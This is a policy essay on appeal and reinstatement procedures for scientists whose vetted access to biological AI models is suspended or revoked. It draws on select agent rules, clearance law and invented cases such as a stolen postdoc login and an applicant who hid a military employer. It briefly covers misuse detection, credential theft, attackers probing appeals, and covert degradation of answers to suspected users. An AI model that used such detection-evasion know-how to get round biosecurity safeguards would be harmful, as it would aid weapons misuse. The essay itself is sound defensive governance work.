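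The FBI does a security risk assessment before CDC or APHIS approves anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes it as an electronic records check. The applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, mental health, military and terrorism records. An approval lasts at most three years, and the agencies can cancel it earlier if new information emerges.

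Under eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, an approval "will be" revoked if the person falls under a fixed statutory bar. The bars cover anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- is a fugitive, uses controlled drugs unlawfully, or is in the United States unlawfully;
- has a formal finding of mental unfitness or a commitment to a mental institution on record;
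- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as supporting terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident;
- acts for such a country's government, or for a terrorist organisation.

The law calls these people "restricted persons", and the agencies have no discretion to let them keep their access.

Officials may deny, limit or revoke an approval on two broader grounds. The first is that a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent organisation, or working as an agent of a foreign power. The second is that officials consider the step necessary to protect public health and safety, which could cover almost anything. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires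 the health secretary to consult the Attorney General before limiting or denying access on the first ground.

### A written appeal with no hearing

eCFR's *Administrative review* (2012) gives a researcher 180 days to appeal against the denial, limitation or revocation of an access approval. A laboratory has only 30 days to contest the denial, suspension or revocation of its registration. Either appeal must be in writing and state the facts it relies on. The health secretary, or an official acting for the secretary, makes the final decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* (2012) sets the same deadlines for cases at APHIS, where the agency's head decides.

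Neither rule provides for a hearing or sets a deadline for the decision. The health secretary may rely on evidence the researcher never sees if disclosure could compromise national security or a police investigation. If the case reaches court, the judge can read that evidence privately and let the government give the researcher a summary of it to respond to.

According to the FAQ, a researcher who is a restricted person keeps that status throughout the appeal, and the laboratory must take back their keys or change the locks. Under section 73.8 of the health department's regulations, a laboratory's registration also stays revoked or suspended until the final decision.

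An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* was harder on individuals. It gave everyone 30 days to appeal, and appeals went to the Attorney General if the loss of access was based on the Attorney General's findings. The current version has neither provision, though CDC and APHIS presumably still have to ask the FBI about its records.

The longer deadline is useful because old records can be hard to find. FBI staff told the inspector general that collecting everything for one assessment could take two weeks to six months, partly because many state and local court files were not computerised. A researcher trying to correct such a file might need just as long. But a long deadline for the researcher is harmless only if the agency decides appeals quickly, which the rules do not require.

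### How many people lose access, and how many appeal

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) gives totals for the system's first two years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Annual Report 2023* and the following year's report give recent totals.

| Period | Cleared for access | Restricted | Appeals | Restrictions overturned |
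|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 11,830 | 72 | 20 | 6 |
| 2023 | 2,796 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4,210 | 18 | 4 | 0 |

In each period, the FBI restricted fewer than 1 in 150 of the people it assessed. Seven of the 27 appeals succeeded, but these numbers are too small to show a trend. The recent figures for people cleared include renewals and researchers approved at several laboratories. The reports also don't separate first-time applicants from people who lost existing access.

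All 35 restrictions in 2023 and 2024 were based on fixed bars. Convictions and unlawful immigration status accounted for 26 of them. The published counts cover only restricted persons, so they may leave out anyone the agencies turned away on suspicion alone.

A fixed bar limits what an appeal can achieve. A scientist with a 30-year-old fraud conviction can't argue that it has no bearing on their work with anthrax, whereas a clearance judge would weigh its age and the person's conduct since. The scientist can win by persuading the state to expunge the conviction or by showing that it belongs to somebody else. The burden of proof is generally on the person appealing. As of 2005, the FBI had no limit on repeat appeals and had overturned at least one restriction it had earlier upheld.

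Mistakes in such records are common enough to justify an appeal. By March 2004 the FBI had found more than 1,300 duplicate records in the CDC and APHIS databases. The agencies had created them by opening a new record whenever someone reapplied after changing their name or job. The programme now gives each person a permanent number that they keep when they change laboratories. An AI provider could do the same, so that it still recognises a virologist who has a new university email address.

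### Joseph Poett and a letter from 1992

An appeal can take much longer when access was refused on suspicion. In January 1992 Joseph Poett wrote to the British ambassador to express regret for taking part in the Irish Northern Aid Committee, known as Noraid. He feared that money he had helped raise might have "fallen into the wrong hands". Fourteen years later Poett, by then a chemist at the Agriculture Department, applied for access to select agents. CDC refused on 5 September 2006.

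In *Poett v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how the FBI wrongly labelled Poett a restricted person, even though involvement with a terrorist organisation is one of the discretionary grounds. The FBI had also left out the word "knowing", although the law requires suspicion of knowing involvement. The inspector general's report had similarly merged the restricted-person and discretionary grounds a year earlier, so the confusion probably went beyond Poett's case.

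Poett's lawyer pointed out both errors within weeks. CDC passed the appeal to the FBI, which took until May 2007 to uphold its own finding. The FBI replied that Poett had not shown an error about his "conviction status", although the case did not involve a conviction. CDC then upheld the refusal. When Poett asked again, the same CDC official admitted that Poett was not a restricted person but still refused him access, this time on suspicion.

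In September 2009 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sent the case back because she couldn't tell whether the FBI suspected Poett of knowing involvement. Less than three months later, the FBI said it no longer did, and Poett became eligible (*Poett v. United States of America*, 2010). This was more than three years after the refusal. The judge later held that he didn't qualify for reimbursement of his legal costs, because she had only asked the government for an explanation and had not ruled in his favour (*Poett v. United States of America et al*, 2012).

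Poett suffered less than many people who lose a clearance, because his employer put him on paid leave for only a week before he returned to his job. But in 2006, a reviewer outside the FBI and the CDC division could have asked the question that eventually settled the case. An AI provider can avoid the same delay by requiring the appeal reviewer to check that evidence supports every part of the rule cited in the notice. If the rule forbids "knowingly" sharing a login, for example, the provider needs evidence that the virologist shared it knowingly.

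### The employer's suitability assessment

A clean record is not enough to work with Tier 1 agents, the pathogens that carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties. They include the smallpox and Ebola viruses, and 119 of the 230 registered institutions worked with Tier 1 agents in 2024. Nipah virus was not in this group at the end of that year, but eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) now lists it as Tier 1, so some scientists came under stricter rules without changing their work.

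For Tier 1 agents, the employer must judge whether each scientist is suitable, before they start and for as long as they have access. It relies partly on what scientists report about themselves and their colleagues. If a concern arises, the employer can suspend access while it investigates. If it ends someone's access, it must tell the government immediately and give the reason.

The scientist has much weaker protection against an employer's finding of unsuitability than against the FBI. The federal appeal covers CDC and APHIS decisions about access approvals, not the employer's finding. In its guidance, the Federal Select Agent Program says employers "might consider" an internal appeal, perhaps with reviewers from security, human resources and the legal department, but doesn't require one. It also warns that losing access can severely damage a career, and recommends that managers consult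 the institution's lawyers before deciding.

The select agent model guarantees an appeal for the wrong kind of decision. A researcher can always contest a finding that they have a criminal conviction, which court records would confirm or disprove, but may have no way to contest a manager's opinion that they have become unreliable. That opinion has a greater need for independent review because it is more likely to reflect a personal quarrel or a misunderstanding. An AI provider could make the same mistake by allowing appeals over identity checks while treating its safety team's judgement as final. A university that reports its own virologist as unsuitable should also have to show the provider that someone other than the virologist's manager reviewed the decision.

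### Why a voluntary opt-out helps

The guidance also encourages employers to let scientists "opt out" of Tier 1 access for a defined period, typically because of a long illness or other extended leave. Managers may agree to a scientist's request if they would otherwise consider the scientist suitable. The employer doesn't have to report an opt-out to the government. If it ended the scientist's access instead, it would have to report the reason, and the scientist might need a new security risk assessment, with new fingerprints, before returning.

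The main benefit of opt-outs is that a scientist can give up access without admitting to a problem or facing an accusation. Someone whose marriage is collapsing may hide it if the only alternative is a review that could end their career. But a person planning an attack has no reason to opt out, so opt-outs can't replace suspensions.

A virologist who goes on six months' leave could switch off vetted AI access and keep the ordinary account, so that a thief who stole the login would get only the general model. The virologist would lose almost nothing, because the vetted model would sit unused during the leave anyway. To restore access after the leave, the provider would need to check only that the virologist still works at the university and on the approved project.

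A provider could also use an opt-out to suspend a flagged virologist without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, by telling them to step back "voluntarily" or face revocation. To prevent this, only the researcher should be able to start an opt-out, and the provider should record it separately from suspensions. If the provider is already investigating a flag, it should send a proper notice of suspension even if the virologist offers to stop.

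### Records and research judgements

The table compares the select agent system with the clearance procedure for contractors.

| | Contractor's security clearance | Select agent access approval |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Thirteen guidelines, applied to the whole person | Fixed bars, which require revocation; suspicion or public health, which permit it |
| Decision-maker | An administrative judge, then an appeal board | CDC or APHIS, using the FBI's findings; the same agency decides the appeal |
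| Hearing | Yes, if either side wants one | None required |
| Deadline for the person | 20 days to answer the allegations; 15 days to give notice of an appeal | 180 days to appeal |
| Interim status | Access can continue unless officials suspend it over an imminent threat | No access during the appeal |

A provider needs parts of both. Suppose it revokes the virologist's access because the same name appears on a sanctions list. A passport and a date of birth could settle the appeal in a day, without a hearing or anyone who understands biology. The same is true if the provider believes that the virologist has left the university or that the laboratory's registration has lapsed. The select agent model works well for these disputes if the reviewer has a short deadline, because suspending access for a day or two while somebody checks a document does little harm.

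No document can settle whether a virologist's 20 questions about viral mutations were vaccine research, so appeals in such cases need something closer to a clearance hearing. A fixed rule, such as ending access for anyone who asks how a virus could spread more easily, would make appeals quick, because the reviewer would only have to confirm that the virologist typed the question. But vaccine researchers have good reasons to ask it, so many of the revocations would be wrong even though the researcher did ask the question.

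Fixed bars also fail to exclude people who pose a risk but have no record. The FBI began its assessments in 2003, and the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins kept his access until late 2007. A provider can reasonably treat a virologist's select agent approval as evidence of identity and a clean record, but not of why the virologist asked a particular question.

One government agency may not accept another's approval in place of its own check. In 2003 the Defense Department asked for an exemption from the select agent check for 400 staff who already had security clearances, but the FBI and its partner agencies refused because the law didn't allow exemptions. The inspector general later found that the check covered databases that clearance investigations didn't routinely search, including one on known terrorists and their associates.

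The way the system treats whole laboratories is also worth copying. A laboratory with serious problems that pose no imminent danger can agree to a corrective action plan with target dates and keep working under close supervision. If it declines a plan, it normally has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension or revocation. Officials can also suspend only the affected part of a registration. In 2023 and 2024 they suspended no registrations and revoked one. An AI provider that found shared logins or poor record-keeping at a university could offer it the same choice, so that the virologist could keep working while administrators fixed the problem.

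## Running an appeal against an AI provider's decision

Researchers who lose a clearance or a select agent approval can look up where to appeal, but a virologist who loses vetted AI access usually can't. Published proposals for managing access to biological AI don't set out an appeal route either. The most detailed ones explain how to grant scientists access, but not how to restore it after a mistake.

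### What the managed-access proposals leave out

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, has no procedure for suspending or revoking a user's access, and no appeal process. It sorts AI tools for biology into four risk levels. At the highest level, anyone who wants the full model needs a specific project, and the developer might check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. If a user later makes unusual requests, the developer can follow up with the user or have the tool refuse to answer.

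*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes a system modelled on the checks banks make on customers. A research institution vouches for each user, and the provider watches for activity that doesn't fit the declared project. In the paper's example, the system flags an influenza vaccine researcher whose sequences resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer lets the work continue. The same sequences would be examined more closely if they came from someone who claimed to study mitochondria.

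They want a person to review every case before the provider suspends anyone, although the system may freeze a flagged output in the meantime. Freezing the output works for a single odd result, but it works less well when someone has stolen the login, because the thief can ask for something else.

Feldman and colleagues leave deadlines and appeals to whoever runs the system, because providers differ in their users and resources. But other parts of their scheme make appeals essential. Providers would share a list of excluded users, so one provider's mistake could shut a virologist out of several models. A university that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for everyone, which gives it a reason to disown a flagged researcher. A provider should therefore keep a researcher's name off any shared list until the appeal is over.

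The AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no appeal procedure in its guidance either. Its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes responses that become more severe with the threat, from blocking an answer to contacting the police. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes an experimental measure in which the provider secretly slows the model down for a suspected user, or gives them useless or wrong answers. The taxonomy warns that this could seriously mislead a legitimate user. A virologist can't contest a restriction they don't know about, and might design an experiment around the false answers, so providers shouldn't do this to vetted researchers.

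Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* comes closest to demanding such appeals, though for AI companies rather than scientists. It argues that a developer whose model the government restricts should get written reasons, a specified way to have the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority. A laboratory cut off by an AI developer needs much the same protections.

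More laboratories will soon be in that position, because the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) plans tiered access to its own data and AI tools. Guerra, who worked on a roadmap by the research organisation RAND, wanted legitimate scientists to be the ones using the datasets most open to misuse (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

### A model procedure

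A provider could adopt the following steps now and adjust the deadlines with experience:

1. The provider suspends access and immediately sends a basic notice. The reasons follow as soon as it is safe to send them.
2. An employee on call confirms or lifts the suspension within 24 hours. A second reviewer who understands the biology looks at it afresh within three working days. Nobody has to ask for these reviews.
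3. The researcher can appeal from the first day until 30 days after the reasons arrive.
4. Someone outside the team that ordered the suspension decides the appeal within five working days.
5. If the provider revokes access, the researcher has another 30 days to appeal. A panel of three decides within 20 working days.
6. The researcher receives a written outcome. The case reopens if either side finds important new evidence, or if the provider discovers a fault in its system.

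The deadline for deciding suspension appeals has to be short, because a decision after day 14 would often come too late to matter. Revocation appeals need longer, because a university may take two weeks to find an old approval letter, and a panel that rushed would have to decide without it.

During a revocation appeal, the provider can cut off all access or leave the researcher with restricted access. Cutting off all access is safer if the evidence is strong, but if the revocation was a mistake, it does more harm the longer the panel takes. Anthropic already uses a partial approach for new applicants to its cybersecurity scheme, who can use a lower tier they qualify for while the company considers them for a higher one.

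Half a page is enough for the written outcome to cover the facts, the rule, the researcher's explanation and what now works. A single line would be quicker to write and reveal less to an attacker, but the researcher wouldn't learn from it which questions are now safe to ask.

### Who may appeal

In Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme, only an organisation's owner or administrator can apply on its behalf. A provider might restrict appeals in the same way. The institution signed the contract, can confirm what the laboratory is working on, and can stop colleagues from sending conflicting accounts of what happened. However, it may put its own access ahead of the researcher's.

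The principal investigator, who leads the laboratory, knows the research better than an administrator does. But the investigator may have given out the shared password, and would then have a reason to blame a postdoc.

Anyone whose access has stopped should be able to appeal. The investigator can appeal on behalf of the laboratory, and the institution can appeal on behalf of all its users, but neither should be able to withdraw someone else's appeal. If the institution no longer sponsors the researcher, the reviewer can still find that the researcher did nothing wrong, but access can't resume without a sponsor.

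For an applicant who never had access, a brief explanation and the chance to reapply will usually do.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs the approved application, the complete sessions around the flagged requests, the notice, the researcher's reply and any evidence the provider withheld. For comparison, the reviewer should see how often other vetted virologists ask similar questions.

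It is less obvious whether the reviewer should see the classifier's score. The score is evidence, but a reviewer who reads "97% likely to be harmful" first may accept it without examining the case. The provider can show the score after the reviewer has written down a first opinion.

An appeal depends heavily on records the provider made before the dispute. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) lists audit logs and intent logging among the safeguards for sensitive biological data. A sentence the virologist typed about the purpose of a session when starting it would be better evidence than an explanation written after a suspension. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose logs that others can verify, but note that institutions have limited capacity to review such records and act on them. Verifiable logs would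 help in an appeal because the provider otherwise controls nearly all the evidence.

### Who decides

| Reviewer | For | Against | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second employee | Quick, and the file stays inside the company | Has the same employer as the first decision-maker | Suspensions |
| A panel with an outside biologist | Can tell whether the questions make scientific sense | Harder to convene, and the biologist may be a rival | Revocations |
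| An outside body shared by providers | More independent, and gains experience from many cases | Would hold sensitive files from several companies | Revocations, especially at small providers |
| A government adjudicator | Can read classified evidence and may be able to bind officials | Likely to be slow, and some scientists won't trust it | Withdrawals the government ordered |

A second employee is enough to hear an appeal against a suspension that should end within days. An appeal against a revocation could go to a panel of an employee from outside the safety team, an outside biologist, and an outside chair with experience of judging disputes, so that the two outsiders can outvote the company. A body shared by providers could recruit the outsiders, so that a provider couldn't quietly replace a chair who often ruled against it.

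Carter and Butchello's interviews suggest why a government body is a poor default choice to hear appeals. Some interviewees thought that a US government platform for biological AI would deter users abroad. One said that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. An appeal file would reveal far more about those interests than a registration form would.

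The panel's decision should bind the provider, because an advisory panel would be easier to ignore in the cases where the provider has the most reason to protect its first decision. The provider can suspend a restored user again if new evidence appears, which answers the possible objection that it will be blamed if that user causes harm.

### Burden and standard of proof

The provider should have to justify both suspensions and revocations. It can suspend access if it has a specific reason to suspect danger and the researcher has not yet explained it, but to revoke access for misconduct, it must show that the misconduct probably happened.

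The researcher still has to support their explanation with evidence. Anthropic advises security applicants to link to sources it can check independently, and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. In an appeal, the provider could check the explanation against a public grant record or by calling the university's biosafety officer.

| What the reviewer concludes | Appeal against suspension | Appeal against revocation |
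|---|---|---|
| The explanation checks out | Restore access | Restore access |
| Serious doubt remains, but misconduct isn't probable | Block the dangerous topics and restore the rest | Replace the revocation with a restriction |
| Misconduct is probable | Keep the suspension while the provider considers revocation | Uphold the revocation |

The reviewer should judge the evidence as it stands on the day of the appeal, because a suspension that was justified when it was imposed may no longer be justified a few days later. If the reviewer may ask only whether the original decision was reasonable, a researcher in that position will lose the appeal even though the current evidence supports reinstatement.

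### A virologist starts a new project

The first of three invented cases begins in March 2027. A university virologist has vetted access for an influenza vaccine project. The laboratory wins a grant to study how coronaviruses escape antibodies, but nobody updates the application.

- **Monday 1 March, 22:40.** The virologist asks 14 questions about mutations that help a coronavirus escape antibodies. The system suspends vetted access and sends a basic notice.
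- **Tuesday 2 March.** The employee on call reads the session, confirms the suspension and sends the reasons with the 14 questions attached.
- **Wednesday 3 March.** The virologist sends the grant letter, names the university's biosafety officer and appeals.
- **Thursday 4 March.** The second reviewer phones the officer, using the number on the university's website, and confirms the project. The virologist gets vetted access back for everything except antibody escape.
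- **Tuesday 9 March.** The appeal reviewer finds that the questions fit the new grant. The university submits the new project for approval.
- **Friday 12 March.** The provider approves it and lifts the remaining block.

The virologist lost vetted access for three days and was blocked from one topic for another eight. The suspension was reasonable because the questions concerned a more dangerous virus and were unrelated to the approved work. The longer block on the one topic was also reasonable, because a real grant doesn't show that the provider would have approved the research. The written outcome should say that the cause was an out-of-date application and that the reviewer found no misuse.

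If the virologist had told the provider about the grant in February, none of this would have happened. A provider that approves changes in a few days will get more of these updates than one that makes the laboratory submit a new application.

### A postdoc's stolen login

*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, counts credential sharing and spoofing among the main obstacles to verified access. Access can spread beyond even a small, hand-picked group. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) mentions reports that unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos within days of its announcement in April 2026.

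- **Saturday 6 March, 03:15.** Someone uses a postdoc's login from an unfamiliar device in another country and asks how to produce a toxin. The system suspends the whole login. It notifies the postdoc and the person who oversees the programme at the university, but holds back the reasons for now.
- **Saturday, 09:00.** The employee on call phones the overseer, who reaches the postdoc. By 14:00 the provider has confirmed the postdoc's identity by video and explained what happened.
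- **Monday 8 March.** University IT staff find password-stealing software on the postdoc's laptop. The second reviewer sees that all the toxin questions came from the unfamiliar device.
- **Tuesday 9 March.** The provider restores access through a new login with a physical security key.

The postdoc never needs to appeal, and the rest of the laboratory keeps working throughout. If an appeal were needed, the form would have to work without the stolen login, because otherwise the thief could file the appeal.

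A dangerous user might also claim that a thief asked the questions, so the second reviewer shouldn't accept the claim just because the postdoc sounds upset on a video call. If the questions had come from the postdoc's usual laptop, during a conversation about the postdoc's own experiment, theft would be much less plausible. The provider holds most of this evidence, so it shouldn't expect the postdoc to prove the theft without its help.

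### An applicant who hid the real institution

In January, a company obtained vetted access by posing as a vaccine start-up working with a named public research institute. The applicant works for a military laboratory abroad and wants to make a virus spread more easily.

- **Wednesday 10 March.** The applicant uploads a draft report that names the military laboratory as their employer and describes the transmission experiments. The provider suspends access.
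- **Thursday 11 March.** The provider sends the reasons and quotes the report. It adds that it has information linking the company to accounts it banned earlier, but doesn't reveal that the link is a shared payment card.
- **Monday 15 March.** The applicant replies that the military laboratory is only a customer. The second reviewer keeps the suspension and writes to the public institute.
- **Tuesday 23 March.** The institute answers that it has never heard of the company. A senior manager renews the suspension, which would otherwise lapse the next day.
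- **Thursday 25 March.** The provider revokes access for knowingly giving false information about the institution and purpose.
- **Thursday 8 April.** The applicant appeals and asks how the provider found the other accounts.
- **Thursday 29 April.** The panel upholds the revocation.

The panel has to check each part of the rule. The institute's letter and the draft report make it probable that the application was false. Someone can forget to update a form, but is unlikely to be mistaken about their own employer, so the falsehood was probably deliberate. The panel doesn't have to decide whether the applicant wanted a weapon, and its written outcome shouldn't imply that the panel has decided this.

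The panel sees the payment record, but the applicant doesn't. This is fair because the revocation is justified without it. If the payment record were the main evidence, the applicant would need to know enough about it to respond, for example by explaining that two unrelated companies use the same purchasing agent.

### The work behind 100 suspensions a year

A provider with about 6,000 vetted users could expect roughly 100 suspensions a year if it used the detector and hour-long human check from the earlier example before suspending anyone. The estimate below assumes that 30 researchers appeal against suspension, and that the provider revokes 15 researchers' access and 10 of them appeal. It also assumes that each panel member spends eight hours on a case and that an employee spends six hours preparing the file.

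| Task | Cases | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check by the employee on call | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Second review, with notices and correspondence | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Appeal against suspension | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Appeal against revocation | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | | | 930 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, this workload is a little under 60% of one full-time job, and at $150 an hour it costs about $140,000. If all 100 suspended researchers appealed, the total would rise to 1,350 hours. If panels also heard the original 30 suspension appeals, it would rise to 1,650 hours, which is a good reason to have one person hear those.

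The hour-long check before suspension would add about 750 hours, because it covers every flag. That is more time than both kinds of appeal take together, so a provider that wants to save money should look at its detector before it cuts appeals.

The estimate leaves out the fixed costs of keeping someone reachable at night and at weekends, recruiting panel members and building a secure way to share files. It also assumes that cases arrive evenly. If a faulty classifier update suspended 40 laboratories in one afternoon, the second reviews alone would take 160 hours, or almost three days' work for seven biologists. The provider should treat such cases as one fault, fix it and restore access for everyone affected.

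This procedure is practical for vetted access because the provider has relatively few users and already knows who they are. It couldn't handle ordinary account bans, because the first two reviews would take more than 50 million hours for the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026.

### Would appeals help attackers?

An attacker could use appeals to learn what a provider detects, but could learn much of this faster by sending requests to the model and seeing within seconds which wordings are blocked. An appeal takes days and uses up a vetted identity. The provider can reduce the risk further by allowing only one appeal per decision unless there is new evidence, and by checking for similar wording in appeals from supposedly unrelated laboratories.

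The more serious danger is that attackers learn which cover stories work. If a reviewer accepts any fluent account of vaccine research, attackers will soon submit many of them, which an AI model can write. Reviewers should therefore rely on facts they can confirm with someone other than the researcher appealing. If the provider publishes summaries of its decisions, it can say that a laboratory proved its project was legitimate without listing the documents that convinced the reviewer.

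Showing the case file to outside reviewers is also risky because it may contain dangerous information. Most disputes are about why the researcher asked, so a reviewer can often decide without reading the model's most sensitive answers. When a reviewer does need to read them, the provider can choose a biologist who already works with the pathogen and show the file on a system that blocks downloads. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends similar controls, including strict limits on what leaves the system, for researchers who train AI on sensitive biological data.

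These controls also protect the virologist. The file may contain an unpublished idea, and the outside biologist reviewing it may be competing for the same grant. The provider should tell the virologist the proposed reviewer's name in advance and allow an objection. In a small field the reviewer will often know the laboratory, so the provider should exclude collaborators and direct rivals but not acquaintances.

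### What small providers can afford

For small developers, the strongest objection to running appeals is the staff time and money required. Carter and Butchello report that some would struggle even to keep checking email addresses and affiliations, particularly where staff change often. A university group that releases a protein-design tool, for example, may have one programmer and no lawyer.

Under the same assumptions, 10 suspensions a year would take only 93 hours of work, but the fixed costs would barely fall. A panel shared by several providers would spread those costs. Alternatively, a platform that hosts tools for many developers could run appeals for all of them. Carter and Butchello suggest that such platforms could take over user checks and governance, but warn that they would be expensive to set up and maintain.

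Until then, a small developer can ask a biologist at another university to review its few revocations, and can end suspensions quickly when it has no one to investigate them. If its tool is too dangerous for that, the developer probably shouldn't be managing access to it alone.

### Measuring whether the system works

Four measures cover most of what a provider needs to know, but each can look good while the system is failing.

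| Measure | How it can mislead | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first human review | An employee can click "confirm" without reading the file | How often the first review changes the outcome |
| Time to decision | Unfinished cases don't count, and a quick refusal looks efficient | The age of every open case, and the longest wait |
| Overturn rate by cause | A low rate may mean good decisions or timid reviewers | Results from a second panel that rehears a sample |
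| Repeat misuse after restoration | Few cases, and closer monitoring finds more | The rate among similar users who were never suspended |

In the earlier example of 90 cleared users and 10 forgotten ones, the average time to decision is seven days, and it will stay at seven days as long as the other 10 cases remain undecided. The provider should also count the time from when access stopped, not from when somebody opened the appeal.

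The provider should break down the overturn rate by the cause of suspension, because success rates can differ widely. If 18 of 20 appeals over out-of-date applications succeed, but only 1 of 10 over flagged requests, the combined rate is 63%. A virologist with a flagged request can learn almost nothing from that figure. The overturn rate will also fall if the second reviewer starts catching mistakes before anyone appeals, even though that is an improvement. The provider should therefore also publish the share of all suspensions it reverses at any stage.

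To check whether reviewers are too reluctant to overturn decisions, the provider can give a second panel 10 cases in which the first panel upheld the loss of access, without revealing the result. If the second panel would have restored access in four of them, a low overturn rate doesn't show that the original decisions were sound. The researchers in those four cases should also get a new hearing.

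Repeat misuse is the hardest figure to interpret. If a provider restores access for 60 researchers and none misuses the model again, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Some misuse will also go undetected. False alarms can inflate the figure, because a virologist who returns to the same research will probably trigger the same classifier, so the provider should count only misuse that a reviewer has confirmed. It should always publish the figure beside the number of researchers it reinstated, since a provider that reinstated no one would also have no repeat misuse.

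## Reinstatement and clearing the record

A researcher who wins an appeal still needs the provider to restore access, and may need other companies to stop treating them as a suspect.

How a provider should restore access depends on why it was withdrawn. If the withdrawal was a mistake, the provider should restore the original access. If the researcher broke a rule but can fix the problem, the provider can restore access with conditions. A researcher who lost access for serious misconduct, such as lying on an application, should have to wait and then apply again.

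### Restoring access after a mistake

Restoration should put the researcher back where they were, with the same model, topics and colleagues. The provider shouldn't tell a wrongly suspended user to reapply, the way OpenAI's support did in August 2026. A new application can fail for reasons unrelated to the suspension. The researcher's passport may have expired, the university's authorised signatory may be on leave, or the programme may be full. The refusal would look like confirmation of the original suspicion to anyone who saw it later.

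Even a good application process rejects some legitimate people. If it admits 95% of them, four or five of the 90 researchers whom reviewers cleared in the earlier example would lose their access by having to reapply. The time reapplying takes is reasonable after a justified revocation, but a wrongly suspended researcher would lose that time because of the provider's error.

A long absence justifies some new checks. US nuclear plants must vet anyone who enters their protected areas without an escort. eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* sets the checks for a returning worker according to the length of the gap in access. The table covers workers whose earlier access ended on good terms.

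| Time without access | Main checks before or soon after return |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Consent, personal history and identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Also employment history, which the plant can finish within five business days after the worker returns |
| More than a year but less than three | A fuller employment history and a new psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | The same checks as for a newcomer |

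After suspending a virologist by mistake for two weeks, an AI provider would need to confirm only that the virologist still controls the login and works at the same university. If the provider tightened its admission criteria during the suspension, it should apply the new criteria to every existing user on the same date, not just to those it wrongly suspended.

### Waiting a year to reapply

People denied a US security clearance must wait at least a year before reapplying to the same agency, according to ClearanceJobs. DCSA accepts requests from soldiers and civilian employees starting a year after the denial or revocation. The request must include supporting statements from the person's part of the Defense Department and evidence that the person has resolved the original problem.

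A contractor's employer has to file the reapplication, and the director of DOHA, the department's hearings office, decides whether to reconsider the case. *Clearance Revoked*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, says that a refusal starts another one-year wait.

A contractor who lost a clearance by refusing to cooperate can ask for it back early by showing good cause, according to the eCFR. If the director denies the request, the contractor can reapply one year after the revocation, so the time already spent waiting counts toward that year.

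Sources disagree about when a contractor's usual one-year wait to reapply begins. *Clearance Revoked* counts from the first unfavourable decision, while ClearanceJobs (2025) counts from the final denial. An AI provider should use the earlier date, so that nobody waits longer because they appealed. In the invented case of the applicant who hid a military laboratory, the provider revoked access on 25 March 2027 and the panel upheld the decision on 29 April. Under this rule, the applicant could reapply from 25 March 2028, whether or not they had appealed.

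A year is a long time to go without a frontier model, given that Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in the five months to November 2026. A provider could reserve the full year for deliberate deception and evasion, and let someone who lacked a document reapply once they have it.

The provider should ask for evidence of what has changed, as DCSA does, because waiting alone doesn't make anyone safer. If the applicant still works for the military laboratory in 2028 and wants to do the same experiments, the provider has the same reason to refuse.

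### Returning on conditions

Many breaches are too serious to ignore but don't justify a year's exclusion. The clearance system handles such cases with conditional clearances, which are for people who have only partly resolved a problem (definition quoted in ClearanceJobs, 2017). For example, a contractor with large debts might keep a clearance while following a repayment plan.

DCSA extended conditional clearances to contractors in February 2024. The contractor and the employer's security officer must both acknowledge the conditions, and the contractor has 20 days to respond, according to ClearanceJobs. DCSA removes the condition after a year if no new unresolved problems have appeared, according to its *Conditional Eligibility Determination Fact Sheet*.

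DCSA's *Update on Conditional Eligibility Determination Process* (2024) presents the change as moving cases out of due process and into monitoring. This gets people back to work sooner, but it could tempt an innocent person to accept conditions instead of contesting the allegation. An AI provider should let a virologist accept conditions while continuing the appeal, and should not treat acceptance as an admission.

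The DEA has also restored drug registrations in return for added duties, though this doesn't always work. In late 2007 it suspended the registrations of three warehouses owned by the drug wholesaler Cardinal Health. Cardinal paid $34 million in a 2008 settlement and promised to maintain a programme to detect drugs being diverted to illegal use. In February 2012 the DEA suspended the registration of one of the same warehouses, in Lakeland, Florida, over its oxycodone sales to pharmacies. Cardinal accepted a two-year suspension there in May. A company can have a compliance programme and still fill suspicious orders, so an AI provider should prefer reinstatement conditions whose results it can check.

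| Condition | When it helps | How the provider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower topics | The laboratory worked outside its approved project | The system blocks the other topics |
| Separate logins with physical security keys | People shared a password | The system refuses a login without its key |
| A named supervisor | The provider needs to know who is at the keyboard | The supervisor confirms the list of users each month |
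| Closer logging | The purpose of some requests is still unclear | A reviewer who understands the biology reads the sessions |

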